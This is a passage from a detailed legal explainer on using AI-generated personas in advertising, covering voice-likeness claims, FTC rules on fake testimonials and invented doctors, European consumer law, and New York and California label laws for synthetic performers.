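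No court has decided whether Lovo broke the law. The actors amended their training claim, and Lovo asked the court to dismiss it again in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Lovo's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) called the new version "conclusory, speculative." Lovo then filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a company liquidates, and Oetken paused the case on May 28, 2026. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). That is less than Waits's compensatory damages alone, so a customer relying on a vendor like this to cover a claim might recover very little.

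### Sky and ScotRail

A company can face a resemblance claim even if it never used the claimant's recordings. In September 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Scarlett Johansson to lend her voice to ChatGPT. Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the film *Her*, declined. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated new speech features using a voice named Sky, and Altman posted the single word "her". Johansson said her closest friends could not tell Sky's voice from her own. OpenAI withdrew Sky but said it was another actress's natural voice. The *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had hired this actress months before it approached Johansson, and that the casting call mentioned neither Johansson nor the film.

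Researchers at Arizona State University, working for NPR, compared the Sky voice with the voices of about 600 actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98 percent of them, but about a dozen were closer than hers. The software often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as better matches. As with faces, a high similarity score is not enough to show that a voice imitates a particular person.

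Johansson's voice is distinctive and widely known, so a *Midler* claim would have depended on whether OpenAI deliberately imitated it. The casting records are good evidence that it did not. But a false-endorsement claim depends on what the audience is likely to believe, and Altman's post encouraged people to think of Johansson. A company's publicity can therefore expose it to such a claim even when its casting records show no intent to imitate.

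In 2025 the voice-over artist Gayanne Potter said that "Iona", the AI announcer on trains run by ScotRail, Scotland's main train operator, was based on her voice and that she had never agreed to this use. She had made recordings for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish technology company, which answered that it had a contract with her. Software generated each announcement, but her recordings were the source of the voice. ScotRail had paid for the voice but had not signed that contract. It at first treated the matter as one for Potter and ReadSpeaker to resolve, then decided to replace Iona.

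### What the newer statutes add

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects any individual's voice, famous or not. It defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether actual or simulated. The definition covers human impersonators as well as clones. The Act can also make a company liable for distributing software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. An ordinary voice generator with many uses probably falls outside that rule.

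California's SB 1111 fills a gap that *Midler* left in section 3344. The statute protected a person's own voice but not an imitation, and a defendant could have argued that a clone was an imitation. According to Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026), the bill adds digital replicas to the statute, including highly realistic computer-generated versions of a person's voice. It also brings some uses of these replicas under the state's false-impersonation laws. The bill lets an obscure narrator rely on the statute against a clone, though she must still show that the company acted knowingly. The common law still governs human sound-alikes. New California statutes ordinarily take effect on the following January 1, so the company should plan for this one to apply from the start of 2027.

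Both laws still require that the voice identify a particular person. If Karen Miller's voice is a blend that nobody connects with a real person, neither law gives anyone a claim, even if every caller believes she is human. Labeling laws may still apply, although New York's exempts audio advertisements.

### Clearing the voice

The company should first ask the vendor whether the voice came from one speaker or several, who they were, and what each of them signed. A general assurance in the vendor's terms of service is not enough, as Lovo's customers found. Fiverr's basic voice-over license excluded commercials, and buyers had to pay extra for promotional and broadcast rights, which Lovo had not done.

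For Karen Miller, the speaker's written consent should cover AI synthesis, paid advertising and live sales calls, wherever the campaign runs and for as long as it runs. Consent to record 30 scripts does not obviously permit a machine to answer callers' questions about a rash in the speaker's voice. The consent should also say what happens when the license ends. If the vendor cannot produce these documents, the company should choose another voice.

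Prompts and casting notes should describe the sound without naming a celebrity, and nobody should play a star's recording as a reference. "A woman in her thirties, fairly low, unhurried, with a slight Midwestern accent" gives a generator or an actress enough detail. This only helps if the company is not trying to imitate the star. Deleting a name from the notes afterwards would not change the voice, and it would look terrible in court. If the company has already asked a star and been refused, it should give the job to people who were not involved and ask them for a clearly different voice.

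The company should then run listening tests with a panel that includes people who know the likely claimants, such as casting directors, voice agents and regular viewers of skin-care programs. They should hear the voice without the face, because the face may suggest a name or distract from one. As in the review of the face, the company should first ask whether the voice reminds them of anyone. It should then ask whether they believe that person is actually speaking, since *Waits* left open which reaction matters. The test should include improvised answers from the sales agent as well as the finished videos, and some clips should have telephone sound quality, which may hide differences between voices.

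A clean result from a small panel proves less than it seems to. Suppose 20 people who know a certain actress's voice hear Karen Miller and none of them names the actress. If 14 percent of all such listeners would name her, a panel of 20 would still miss it about one time in twenty:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

With 100 listeners, the same calculation lowers the figure from 14 percent to about 3 percent. A test of that size may be worth paying for if the company is worried about a particular star, but hardly for every voice actress in the country.

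Finally, the company should clear a second voice before the launch, so that it can switch the videos and the phone line to that voice at the same time. Tracy-Locke had a safer version of its commercial ready on the day of release. If the panel keeps naming the same actress and the company uses the first voice anyway, her lawyers will ask why it did not use the second.

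## Checking what the persona says about itself and the product

A face and voice that nobody recognizes protect the skin-cream company from claims by a real woman, but not from claims about what Karen Miller says. Suppose her script contains these lines:

- "Hi, I'm Karen."
- "This cream cleared my rash in six weeks."
- "As a dermatologist, I recommend it to my patients."
- "Nobody is paying me to say this."
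- "In a clinical trial, it cleared the rash of eight users in ten within six weeks."

Suppose also that the line about the trial is true and the company can prove it. The lines about her rash, her profession and her pay all break US law, mostly for reasons that would apply to a human presenter too. It is much harder to judge whether "Hi, I'm Karen" breaks the law.

### The FTC's deception test

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive practices in general, and section 12 forbids false advertisements for food, drugs, devices and cosmetics, so the cream is covered either way. The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress, and it still uses that test. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances.

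The FTC does not have to prove that an advertisement fooled anyone. It judges the advertisement as a whole, so Karen's clear skin and ordinary bathroom count as well as her words, and small print may not be enough to correct a false headline. If an advertisement targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. People who have had a painful rash for months may be more willing to believe in a cure than the general public.

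A seller is not liable for every foolish misreading. The letter quotes a 1963 decision that gives the example of the few people who might think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Believing that Karen is a real woman is not foolish in that way. The FTC also presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended it. A prompt asking for "an ordinary customer filming herself at home" would be good evidence of that intent, so the records that protect the company against a likeness claim could be used against it here.

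The FTC presumes that some claims are material, including those the seller states expressly or deliberately implies and those that significantly involve health, safety, effectiveness or cost. For other claims, it may need evidence, such as a reliable consumer survey or proof that people pay more for a product with the advertised feature.

"This cream cleared my rash in six weeks" easily fails this test. It is an express claim about health, and it is false because Karen never had a rash. It fails despite the trial, because the trial result tells people how likely the cream is to work, while Karen's statement makes them think they are hearing from someone it worked for.

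The dermatologist line fails too. The FTC generally leaves honest opinions alone, but it will act if a seller misrepresents the qualifications of the person giving one.

"Nobody is paying me to say this" is literally true, since nobody pays a synthetic persona. But a reasonable viewer would take it to mean that Karen is independent of the company, which wrote her words and owns her. Deleting the line is enough in an obvious advertisement, because people expect presenters to work for the seller. If Karen has her own Instagram account and praises the cream between posts about her garden, the company would also have to disclose its connection to the account.

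### Endorsers who only appear to exist

The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) apply this test to people who recommend products and treat endorsements and testimonials alike. The endorser is the party whose views the message appears to reflect, which "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution."

When the FTC proposed the wording about appearances, one commenter asked it to say explicitly that the wording covered virtual endorsers. Another called the wording ambiguous and said the FTC should name virtual influencers if it meant them. The FTC replied that the wording was not ambiguous and also covered others, such as writers of fake reviews.

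The Guides cover Karen, but they set conditions that she can never meet, because she is synthetic and has no experience of any product. She can describe a cream, but an endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience. If the advertisement represents that she uses the cream, she must have been a genuine user when she gave the endorsement.

The Guides are the FTC's interpretation of section 5 and are not binding by themselves. If the company ignored them, the FTC would still have to prove deception, which would be easy for the line about the rash. The FTC also has a stronger tool for fake testimonials.

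### The 2024 rule on fake testimonials

The rule, Part 465 of Title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, bars businesses from writing, creating or selling a consumer testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the person giving it exists, whether she used the product, or what happened when she did. Karen's line about her rash misrepresents all three. The rule has the force of law, and the FTC can seek civil penalties from businesses that break it.

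The FTC originally proposed to ban every testimonial by someone who "does not exist." As the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) recounts, trade associations objected that this would outlaw satire. The FTC was unsure how much satire was at risk, but it accepted that the ban could cover harmless uses of virtual influencers, so it narrowed the ban by adding the word "materially." FTC staff have since confirmed that the rule does not ban AI avatars outright, including the stock presenters that TikTok offers advertisers. An avatar's testimonial breaks the rule only if the underlying testimonial is fake or false.

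Staff also say the rule covers false accounts of someone's experience, but not false opinions. A real influencer who claims to like a cream she secretly finds greasy has not broken the rule. This probably doesn't excuse "I love this cream" when Karen says it, because the statement would still imply that a customer called Karen exists.

How much the FTC must prove about a company's knowledge depends on what the company did and what the FTC wants from it.

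| Situation | Knowledge the FTC must show |
|---|---|
| A business writes, creates or sells a fake testimonial | None, under the rule's own wording |
| A business spreads a fake testimonial about its own products | It knew or should have known that the testimonial was fake |
| The FTC seeks civil penalties in either situation | It actually knew, or the circumstances fairly imply that it knew, that the conduct was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it |

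The skin-cream company wrote Karen's lines, so it can hardly claim not to know that she is invented. The "should have known" standard matters more if an agency supplied finished videos and said that Karen was a customer. The rule does not require the company to investigate every testimonial, but the FTC expects it to act on warning signs. As an example, the FTC cites its case alleging that Google gave radio presenters a standard script praising a smartphone and refused to supply the phone when asked. A company that provides the script for a testimonial needs a reasonable basis for thinking it is true of the person reading it, and no such basis could exist for Karen.

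Enforcement started slowly. By December 2025 the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Growth Cave, the company in that case, allegedly made false earnings claims and used testimonials from people who did not disclose that they worked for it. In December the FTC also sent warnings to ten companies. The template for the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) mentions penalties of up to $53,088 per violation and has the whole rule attached, which would make it much harder for a recipient to claim later that it did not know about the rule.

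Two larger cases followed in 2026. In April the FTC charged TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. The FTC alleged that TruHeight's employees wrote several thousand five-star reviews and that bots ran social media profiles made to look like real users' accounts. It later finalized a settlement order. In May the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a supposed home-repair business with no technicians. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*, the business allegedly posted fake reviews illustrated with pictures of real people.

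None of these cases involves an AI-generated presenter. TruHeight's bot profiles come closest, since they were invented customers posting comments that software had written.

The FTC has continued to pursue companies over reviews. In October it sued Digital Forensics, alleging deceptive reviews among other things, as Newsroom America (2026) reported, and in November Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims that included suppressing negative reviews. Buyers cannot sue under the rule themselves, but they can sue under state law. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) mentions class actions over similar conduct in Florida, California and Illinois.

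Other parts of the rule could affect a persona with its own following. The company would violate the rule by buying fake followers for Karen's account if it knew or should have known they were fake and they materially misrepresented her influence for a commercial purpose. The rule also bars a business from pretending that a "website, organization, or entity" it controls gives independent opinions on a category of products that includes its own. If Karen ranked ten skin creams and put the company's first, the FTC could argue that her account is such an entity. That argument seems plausible but untested.

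### Where the actor defense stops

The company might answer that Karen is only playing a part, as actors in commercials always have. Under the Guides, some such performances are not endorsements. In one example, a shopper in a supermarket praises a detergent and another shopper decides to try it. Nobody takes this for a real conversation, so it is not an endorsement. A drug company's announcer who praises a painkiller on the company's behalf, without claiming personal experience, is not an endorser either.

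In another example, a well-known actor presents a home exercise machine. If he calls it the most effective and easy-to-use machine he has ever tried, he is endorsing it, even though he is reading a script. He is not endorsing it if he only explains who designed it, which muscles it works and what it costs. By the same distinction, Karen speaks as a customer when she describes her rash but only as an announcer when she reports the trial result.

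To defend the rash line as a dramatization, the company would have to show that the fiction was obvious, which becomes harder the more convincing Karen is as a customer. Two strangers discussing laundry on cue look like a scene from a commercial, but a woman talking into her phone looks like a real customer recording a recommendation, which is presumably why advertisers copy the format.

A safer approach is to use a real customer's story. For example, if the cream cleared a rash in six weeks for a woman named Dana, she could let Karen tell her story. The rule does not forbid an actor from portraying a real person who gave a true testimonial, and FTC staff appear to treat avatars the same way. Under the Guides, an advertisement that seems to show actual customers should still either use them or clearly disclose that the people shown are not customers.

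Karen's skin could also mislead viewers. Under the Guides, an advertiser may not pair an endorsement with a different face if doing so misleads viewers about a material trait of the endorser. The FTC gives the example of a person's complexion in an acne advertisement. If Dana's rash left scars and Karen's face is flawless, a caption reading "AI portrayal of a real customer" may not be enough. It would be better for Karen to say "Dana's rash cleared in six weeks" while the video shows unretouched photographs of Dana. The company should also check that Dana's result is typical, as the trial suggests.

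### Invented doctors

Invented doctors deserve separate treatment because patients often cannot judge medical advice for themselves and may give up effective care. *SB 1146* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill, quotes a 2025 *Rolling Stone* article that found lifelike avatars claiming medical expertise and promoting unproven products on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok. *SB 1146 (Gonzalez) AI Health Advertisement Transparency Act*, a California Senate fact sheet from the bill's author, cites an investigation that found more than 100 videos of fictitious doctors in one month, most of them about beauty, wellness or weight loss.

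That count probably includes some digital replicas, because the fact sheet takes it from a CBS News report about videos impersonating real doctors. The committee also describes a replica of Robert Lustig, a real endocrinologist, that advertised "liquid pearls" for weight loss. A wholly synthetic doctor may well be the safer choice for a fraudster, because there is no real person like Lustig to complain about the use of his face.

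Federal law already covers the false credential. Under the Guides, someone presented as an expert must have the relevant expertise and have used it to evaluate the product. Karen has no medical degree and has never examined the cream. Deleting the word "dermatologist" would not be enough if she still wore a white coat and spoke from a consulting room, because the FTC considers the overall impression.

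California also has AB 489, in effect since January 1, 2026, which prohibits AI systems from misrepresenting themselves as licensed medical professionals, including through misleading titles or letters after a name (Hooper Lundy, *California’s AB 489 Signed into Law*). The boards that license health professionals enforce it, and each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation (BillSponsor, *California Assembly Bill 489*, 2025). If the company's AI sales agent answered 500 calls as "Dr. Miller", that could mean at least 500 violations.

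It is less clear that AB 489 covers Karen's videos, because they advertise a cream. The law concerns what an AI system does and how a company advertises that system. The Institute for Health Policy and Leadership (2026) similarly describes AB 489 as covering AI systems that imply care from a licensed human, and SB 1146 as covering consumer health advertisements.

SB 1146 would have dealt with the videos directly. It applied to synthetic performers and digital replicas shown as health care providers in advertisements for health-related products. The advertiser would have had to disclose clearly that AI had generated or substantially altered the provider, or that the advertisement showed no human provider. The California Medical Association sponsored the bill, and the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) supported it. The Senate passed it 36–0, and in June the Assembly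 committee's analysis listed no registered opposition.

The Assembly Appropriations Committee held California's SB 1146 on August 13, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026), and the bill died when the legislative session ended. Its supporters will have to introduce a new one.

The bill was weak in any case, because it created a new right to sue only for a person whose digital replica an advertiser had used without the disclosure. Nobody would have had this right over an invented doctor. But the optional wording about no human provider was a good idea, because a label that just says "AI-generated" could leave viewers thinking that a real dermatologist wrote the advice and a computer drew the face.

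### Posing as a consumer in Europe

European law relies less on proof that a lie affected anyone's decision. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a general test for misleading advertising that resembles the FTC's, but it also blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances. The blacklist bars traders from falsely representing themselves as consumers and, since 2022, from submitting false consumer reviews or endorsements, or commissioning others to submit them, to promote a product.

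The ban on posing as a consumer fits the rash line well. The company might argue that it represented Karen, not itself, as a consumer, but this seems a weak argument because she speaks only for the company. The ban on false reviews is harder to apply, because "submitting" a review suggests posting it on a shop's website or a review platform, and a court might hesitate to use the word for a scripted video. If the company also posted a five-star review under Karen's name, there would be little doubt that this ban applied.

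The United Kingdom has similar bans in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025. The Act treats a review as fake if it purports to reflect a person's genuine experience but does not, which would cover any review by a synthetic persona claiming to have used the product. The British advertising industry's code also requires advertisers to hold evidence that a testimonial is genuine, and contact details for whoever gave it, unless the testimonial is obviously fictitious. Asking for those contact details is a useful check in any country, since a company that cannot supply them probably should not use the testimonial.

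European regulators may also treat a cream as a medicine if its advertising promises to clear a rash. EU law bars advertisements to the public that cite health professionals' recommendations of a medicine, so hiring a real dermatologist would not necessarily make that line legal.

| Karen's line | United States | European Union | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi, I'm Karen." | Depends on whether her being human is material | Much the same under the general test | Introduce her as an AI presenter |
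| "This cream cleared my rash in six weeks." | Fails | Fails | Tell a real customer's story and name her |
| "As a dermatologist, I recommend it to my patients." | Fails | Fails | Delete it, or in the US quote a real dermatologist who evaluated the cream |
| "Nobody is paying me to say this." | Fails | Fails | Delete it |
| "In a clinical trial, it cleared the rash of eight users in ten within six weeks." | Passes if the evidence is sound | Needs the same evidence, and perhaps approval as a medicine | Keep the trial data on file |

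### When every product claim is true

Suppose the company cuts the script to "Hi, I'm Karen" and the trial result. Viewers still think Karen is human, but everything they hear about the cream is correct. Whether the ad is deceptive depends on whether that mistaken belief is material.

The most helpful precedent is *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), which concerned a commercial in which Rapid Shave shaving cream seemed to let a razor shave sandpaper clean. The "sandpaper" was plexiglass covered with sand. Real sandpaper could be shaved, but only after soaking for about 80 minutes. The Supreme Court held that the undisclosed prop was deceptive even if the underlying claim was true, because viewers thought they were seeing proof of it.

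Colgate objected that this would outlaw ordinary props, such as mashed potato used in place of ice cream that would melt under studio lights. The Court replied that the potato is harmless in the background but deceptive if the commercial invites viewers to admire the ice cream's texture.

Karen can be either kind of prop. If she stands beside a chart and reads out the trial result, her face proves nothing about the cream, and viewers learn as much as they would from a human announcer. If the camera moves in on her smooth cheek while she talks about clear skin, she serves the same purpose as the sandpaper. Her computer-generated complexion seems to be evidence of what the cream does, so the company could fail even if everything it says is true.

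One could argue more broadly that whether she is human is always material. The FTC treats consumer injury and materiality as the same thing, so a buyer who would have chosen differently is injured even if the cream works. Some people may prefer to buy from companies that hire human presenters, just as some care where a product was made. An advertisement's format can also be deceptive even if its product claims are true, under the FTC's policy statement on advertisements disguised as news or independent reviews (FTC, 2016).

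This argument is weaker for an ordinary announcer. A disguised advertisement hides the fact that the seller is speaking, and knowing that fact would give people a reason to discount what they hear. Viewers of Karen's shortened video already know that the company is trying to sell them something. The FTC also chose to allow for virtual influencers in its 2024 rule, which would make little sense if pretending to be human were always material. The agency says it will look closely before bringing a case over a cheap, frequently bought product that people can easily judge, although a medical cream may not be easy to judge.

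Under the FTC's test, the company can probably lawfully leave out that Karen is synthetic when she only announces facts, at least without evidence that buyers care. But the FTC would presume that an express statement such as "I'm a real person, not one of those AI models" is material. The company would then have to explain why it included the statement if it thought buyers didn't care.

The company could also accidentally create evidence against itself. Suppose it gets 150 orders from 10,000 people shown the video with an AI label, and 200 from another 10,000 shown it without one. Chance would typically produce a gap of about √(150 + 200) ≈ 19 orders, so a gap of 50 is unlikely to be luck. But the label might have reduced sales just by covering the product or distracting people. A fairer test would give the second group an equally large label with a neutral message, such as the company's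 address. If the gap remained, the company would have good evidence that Karen's apparent humanity was increasing sales of the cream, and the FTC could ask for the results. Regulators don't have to prove this under laws that require a label whether or not anything is misleading.

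## Deciding whether a United States advertisement needs a label

Two states have passed laws of that kind for synthetic performers. New York's law, section 396-b of its General Business Law, took effect on June 9, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 1050, on September 16, 2026. SB 1050 has no urgency clause or stated start date, so it takes effect on January 1, 2027, under the state's default rule. The two laws differ enough that the same video can need a label in one state but not in the other.

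### What the two statutes require

The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025), which contains the enacted text, requires a business to "conspicuously disclose" a synthetic performer in its advertisement if it knows the advertisement includes one. SB 1050 makes it unlawful to create an advertisement that "prominently includes" a synthetic performer and have it published without a clear and conspicuous disclosure.

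| Element | New York, section 396-b | California, SB 1050 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must label | A business that produces or creates an advertisement for goods or services it deals in | Anyone who creates an advertisement and causes an advertising medium to publish it |
| How the figure was made | Generative AI or "a software algorithm" | Generative AI, in whole or in part |
| Human appearance | Someone intends it to give the impression of a human performance | It gives a "realistic impression" of a human performance |
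| Not recognizable as | Any identifiable natural performer | Any identifiable natural person |
| Knowledge | Actual knowledge | Not mentioned |
| Size of the role | Any | Prominent |
| Audio-only advertisements | Exempt | Covered |
| Advertisements for films, games and other expressive works | Exempt if the figure's use is consistent with its use in the work | Same |
| AI translation of a human performer | Exempt if AI does nothing else | Same, plus other accessibility features |
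| Wording | None prescribed | Close to "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted" |
| Media companies | Exempt | Must stop running the advertisement after receiving a court order against it |

New York's test for human appearance depends on what somebody intended, while California's depends on the result. Suppose the skin-cream company wanted a lifelike woman, but a poor image generator gave Karen Miller waxy skin and six fingers. New York's law would still cover her, but California's might not. If the company wanted a cartoon and got a woman whom viewers take for human, California's law could cover her and New York's might not. The saved prompts would usually show what the company intended.

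New York's law also covers more kinds of software. SB 1050 would not apply to Karen if artists built her with ordinary 3D animation tools and no generative AI, but New York's law might, because its phrase "a software algorithm" could describe almost any graphics program. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), a law firm's client alert, says nobody has tested whether the phrase covers conventional computer graphics.

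Neither law applies if viewers can recognize the figure as a real performer. An unlabeled replica of a famous actress therefore breaks neither, although it may well violate her right of publicity.

New York's knowledge requirement matters mainly to a business that buys a finished video and never asks how the agency made it. The original bill would have counted the knowledge of an "agent or employee", but the enacted version dropped those words, so it is unclear whose knowledge counts inside a company. Good production records can give a business the knowledge that triggers the duty, but Croke Fairchild recommends keeping them, partly because deliberate ignorance looks bad in court. SB 1050 does not mention knowledge, but it treats a violation as a breach of the False Advertising Law, which generally covers what an advertiser knew or should have known. A court might apply that standard to SB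 1050, though the question will rarely arise for a business that asks its agency in writing how it made the video.

California's limit to prominent appearances is less generous than it sounds. A synthetic performer appears "prominently" if it is doing any one of these things:

- demonstrating or illustrating the product or service in the foreground
- providing or voicing the narration or commercial message, on or off camera
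- illustrating or reacting to that narration or message

The last item doesn't require a figure to be in the foreground or to speak. If synthetic women scratch their arms on screen while a narrator says that millions of women have rashes, the synthetic women are illustrating the narration. *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next* (Jablon and Malouf, 2026) mentions only the other two meanings, so an advertiser relying on it could miss the broadest one.

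The states differ most plainly on audio. A radio spot in Karen's voice needs no label in New York but needs a spoken one in California. New York's treatment of a synthetic voice over a video is less clear. The exemption for "audio advertisements" does not cover videos, but the definition of a performer covers only visual or audiovisual performances. If the pictures show only the jar, the company has a decent argument that no performer appears.

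The exemption for expressive works covers film trailers, so a trailer for Tilly Norwood's film could show the character in the same role without a label. An advertisement in which Norwood sells telephones would need a label because it doesn't promote the film.

The translation exemption applies only to human performers, so dubbing Karen into Spanish does not exempt her videos from the label. The exemption would cover a video in which a real customer such as Dana spoke in English and AI supplied only her Spanish voice. Using AI to make her lips match the Spanish is riskier. Croke Fairchild doubts that this "solely" translates, and thinks advertisers are more likely to misapply this exemption than any other part of New York's law. California also exempts other accessibility features, which would probably include a synthetic sign-language interpreter.

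Newspapers, broadcasters and streaming services have no duty under New York's law when they carry someone else's advertisement. In California they can carry it until someone serves them with a court order and enough information to identify the advertisement. They must then take it down in the state as soon as commercially reasonable and technically feasible, and stop accepting payment for it. A platform that creates its own advertisement has the same duties as any other advertiser.

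### Borderline figures

**A crowd in the background.** Mon (2026), in *NY “Synthetic Performer” Law Goes into Effect*, observes that New York's law does not seem to distinguish principal performers from extras, and that many companies plan to label both. An advertiser could reasonably argue that a blurred figure at a bus stop is not giving a "performance", but a label is so easy to add that being the first to test this argument is not worth the risk. In California, people walking past a shop need no label, but people who turn and cheer when the narrator announces the price do, because they are reacting to the commercial message.

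New York's law has no provision on parts of people, so a label is again the safer choice for a synthetic hand wearing a watch. In California, the only doubt is whether the hand counts as a human performer, since it would be in the foreground demonstrating a product. The tech industry's coalition cited a hand modeling a product when it asked for an exemption for illustrative uses. The legislature did not adopt that exemption, which is some evidence that hands count.

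**A stylized figure.** Neither New York's law nor California's covers a talking jar or an obvious cartoon. A figure with slightly enlarged eyes and poreless skin is harder to classify. Croke Fairchild points out that the word "realism" does not appear in New York's statute, so a stylized human could qualify if its maker meant viewers to read it as a person. California's law requires a realistic impression, so it probably would not cover the same figure if viewers could tell at once that it was animated.

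Adjusting the color of a real model's photograph or removing a pimple leaves her recognizable, so neither New York's law nor California's applies. If the company changes her face until even her friends cannot identify her, New York's law may apply, because it covers assets that software has "modified". California's may apply if the company used generative AI for the changes. The same goes for filming an actress and replacing her face with an invented one. A label saying that the video features a synthetic performer would then be more accurate than "no human performer is depicted", since a human did perform.

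**A virtual influencer's unpaid post.** Suppose the company runs an Instagram account for Karen and posts a picture of her applying the cream. Both laws probably require a label even though the company paid nobody for the post, because it owns the account and sells the cream. If the picture only shows Karen with her tomatoes, New York's law probably does not apply, because the picture advertises nothing the company sells. California's definition covers material that is "reasonably expected to induce" a purchase, and a prosecutor could argue that the picture builds an audience for the cream. That argument seems weak for a single post, but it would be stronger against an account in which every fifth post is about the cream. The simplest solution is to label the account's profile as well as each post that sells something.

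A photograph of Karen on a billboard needs a label in New York, because the state's law covers advertisements "in any medium". California's law is less clear. It defines an advertisement broadly enough to include a photograph, but it defines an advertising medium partly as one that distributes "an audio or audiovisual advertisement". The owner of a printed billboard could argue that it distributes neither, but a social media platform could not. California's law therefore probably covers an online photograph of Karen but may not cover a poster.

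### Karen Miller's videos

None of these doubts applies to the skin-cream company's 30 videos. Generative AI made Karen, the company wanted her to look human and she does, and nobody recognizes her as any particular real person. The company knows all this. Karen stands in the foreground and delivers the message. All 30 videos have therefore needed a label in New York since June 9, 2026, and will need one in California from January 1, 2027.

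Limiting the script to the true trial result would not change either answer, because the label laws depend on who appears in the videos, not on what she says.

SB 1050 may also apply to videos that the company made in 2026 if they are still running in January. The law prohibits creating an unlabeled advertisement and causing its publication, and the company might argue that it did both before the law took effect. That argument is weaker for a video that the company places again in February. Replacing all the 2026 videos before the new year would avoid the question.

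One label could serve both states. New York prescribes no wording, so California's "this performance features a synthetic performer" should satisfy it if viewers can easily notice the words. But according to Mon, some advertisers in New York plan to use "AI-generated image", which may not be close enough to California's wording to satisfy that state.

The telephone agent probably falls outside both laws. New York's definition excludes audio-only performances. California's includes voices, but a private telephone call is hard to describe as "published in an advertising medium". Other laws govern AI systems that talk to customers.

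### Advertising in the other states

It is unclear how far New York's law extends beyond the state. Reed Smith's *Fake performer real penalty*, another law firm's alert, says it covers most advertisements that "may reach New York audiences". Croke Fairchild is more cautious. An older part of section 396-b covers advertisements placed before the public "in this state", but the synthetic-performer rule omits that phrase. An Ohio company whose local campaign reached one person in Buffalo would have a good argument that the law does not cover the campaign, but a national advertiser would not want to rely on that argument.

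New York's law was the first of its kind, and Jablon and Malouf expect more states to pass inconsistent laws. Many states already require labels on some AI-made election advertisements, but those laws mostly concern real candidates and would not apply to Karen's cream advertisement.

California's AI Transparency Act, which is separate from SB 1050, requires developers of large public AI generators to embed hidden data in the images, video and audio their systems produce, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Large online platforms must begin showing this data to users in early 2027. Karen's videos may therefore contain a hidden record that AI made them. Viewers cannot see that record, so it does not satisfy either label law, but an investigator could use it to find videos that lack a label.

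Labeling every version is probably cheapest for a national campaign. Otherwise the company would have to produce two sets of videos, keep the unlabeled set out of New York and California, and check each new state law as it appeared.

### The fight over materiality

Advertisers objected to the New York and California laws, mainly because the laws require labels even on advertisements that don't mislead anyone about a product. While New York's bill was before the legislature, the American Association of Advertising Agencies said it would burden brands by "injecting compliance uncertainty into the advertising process" (Huamani, 2026, *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*).

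TechNet, a trade group of technology companies, led the coalition there. In a June 2026 letter, TechNet proposed requiring a label only when the synthetic performer's use was "likely to deceive a reasonable consumer regarding a material claim or characteristic" of the product. It also asked to exempt figures that set a mood or illustrate an idea without endorsing anything, such as blurry people in the background of a lifestyle scene. TechNet repeated the request in its *Floor Alert* (2026), sent to legislators in August, and complained that the bill still covered advertisements "that deceive no one".

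The objection has some force. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach* points out that California does not make every advertisement say "these people are actors". Viewers of an ordinary commercial may think the couple on the sofa are married, and nobody believes the law should correct them. It is hard to see why a synthetic couple does any more harm. The usual answer is that viewers know about actors, so they are not really deceived, but many do not yet expect the people in a commercial to be computer-made. That answer will weaken if synthetic performers become common enough that viewers expect them.

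But TechNet's amendment would have left the bill with very little effect. The False Advertising Law already prohibits advertisements likely to deceive consumers about a material claim, and a label about the performer usually would not correct that deception. The amendment would also have excluded the one false belief the bill was written to correct, that Karen is human, because being human is not a "characteristic of the goods".

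A better threshold would require a label whenever viewers are likely to think the performer is human and to care about that when deciding what to buy. But to prove a violation, prosecutors would again need surveys or sales experiments for each campaign, and advertisers would have to guess the results beforehand. A rule that depends only on whether a synthetic performer appears is cruder, but a small business can apply it without a survey.

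The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave two reasons for requiring a label, which concerned consumers more than convenience. First, synthetic performers can have a flawlessness that is "impossible in real life", which the committee thought could be inherently deceptive. Second, consumers "may wish to consider" whether a company hires real actors. The first reason is strong for skin cream advertisements but weak for car insurance. It also applies to heavily retouched photographs of recognizable models, which need no label. The second depends on how many consumers care, and the committee offered no evidence about that.

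Supporters also said openly that they wanted to protect jobs. SAG-AFTRA said disclosure would give advertisers and consumers "a clear choice" about replacing human performers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said her state's law "respects our creative workforce", and Newsom described SB 1050 as protecting workers, according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026).

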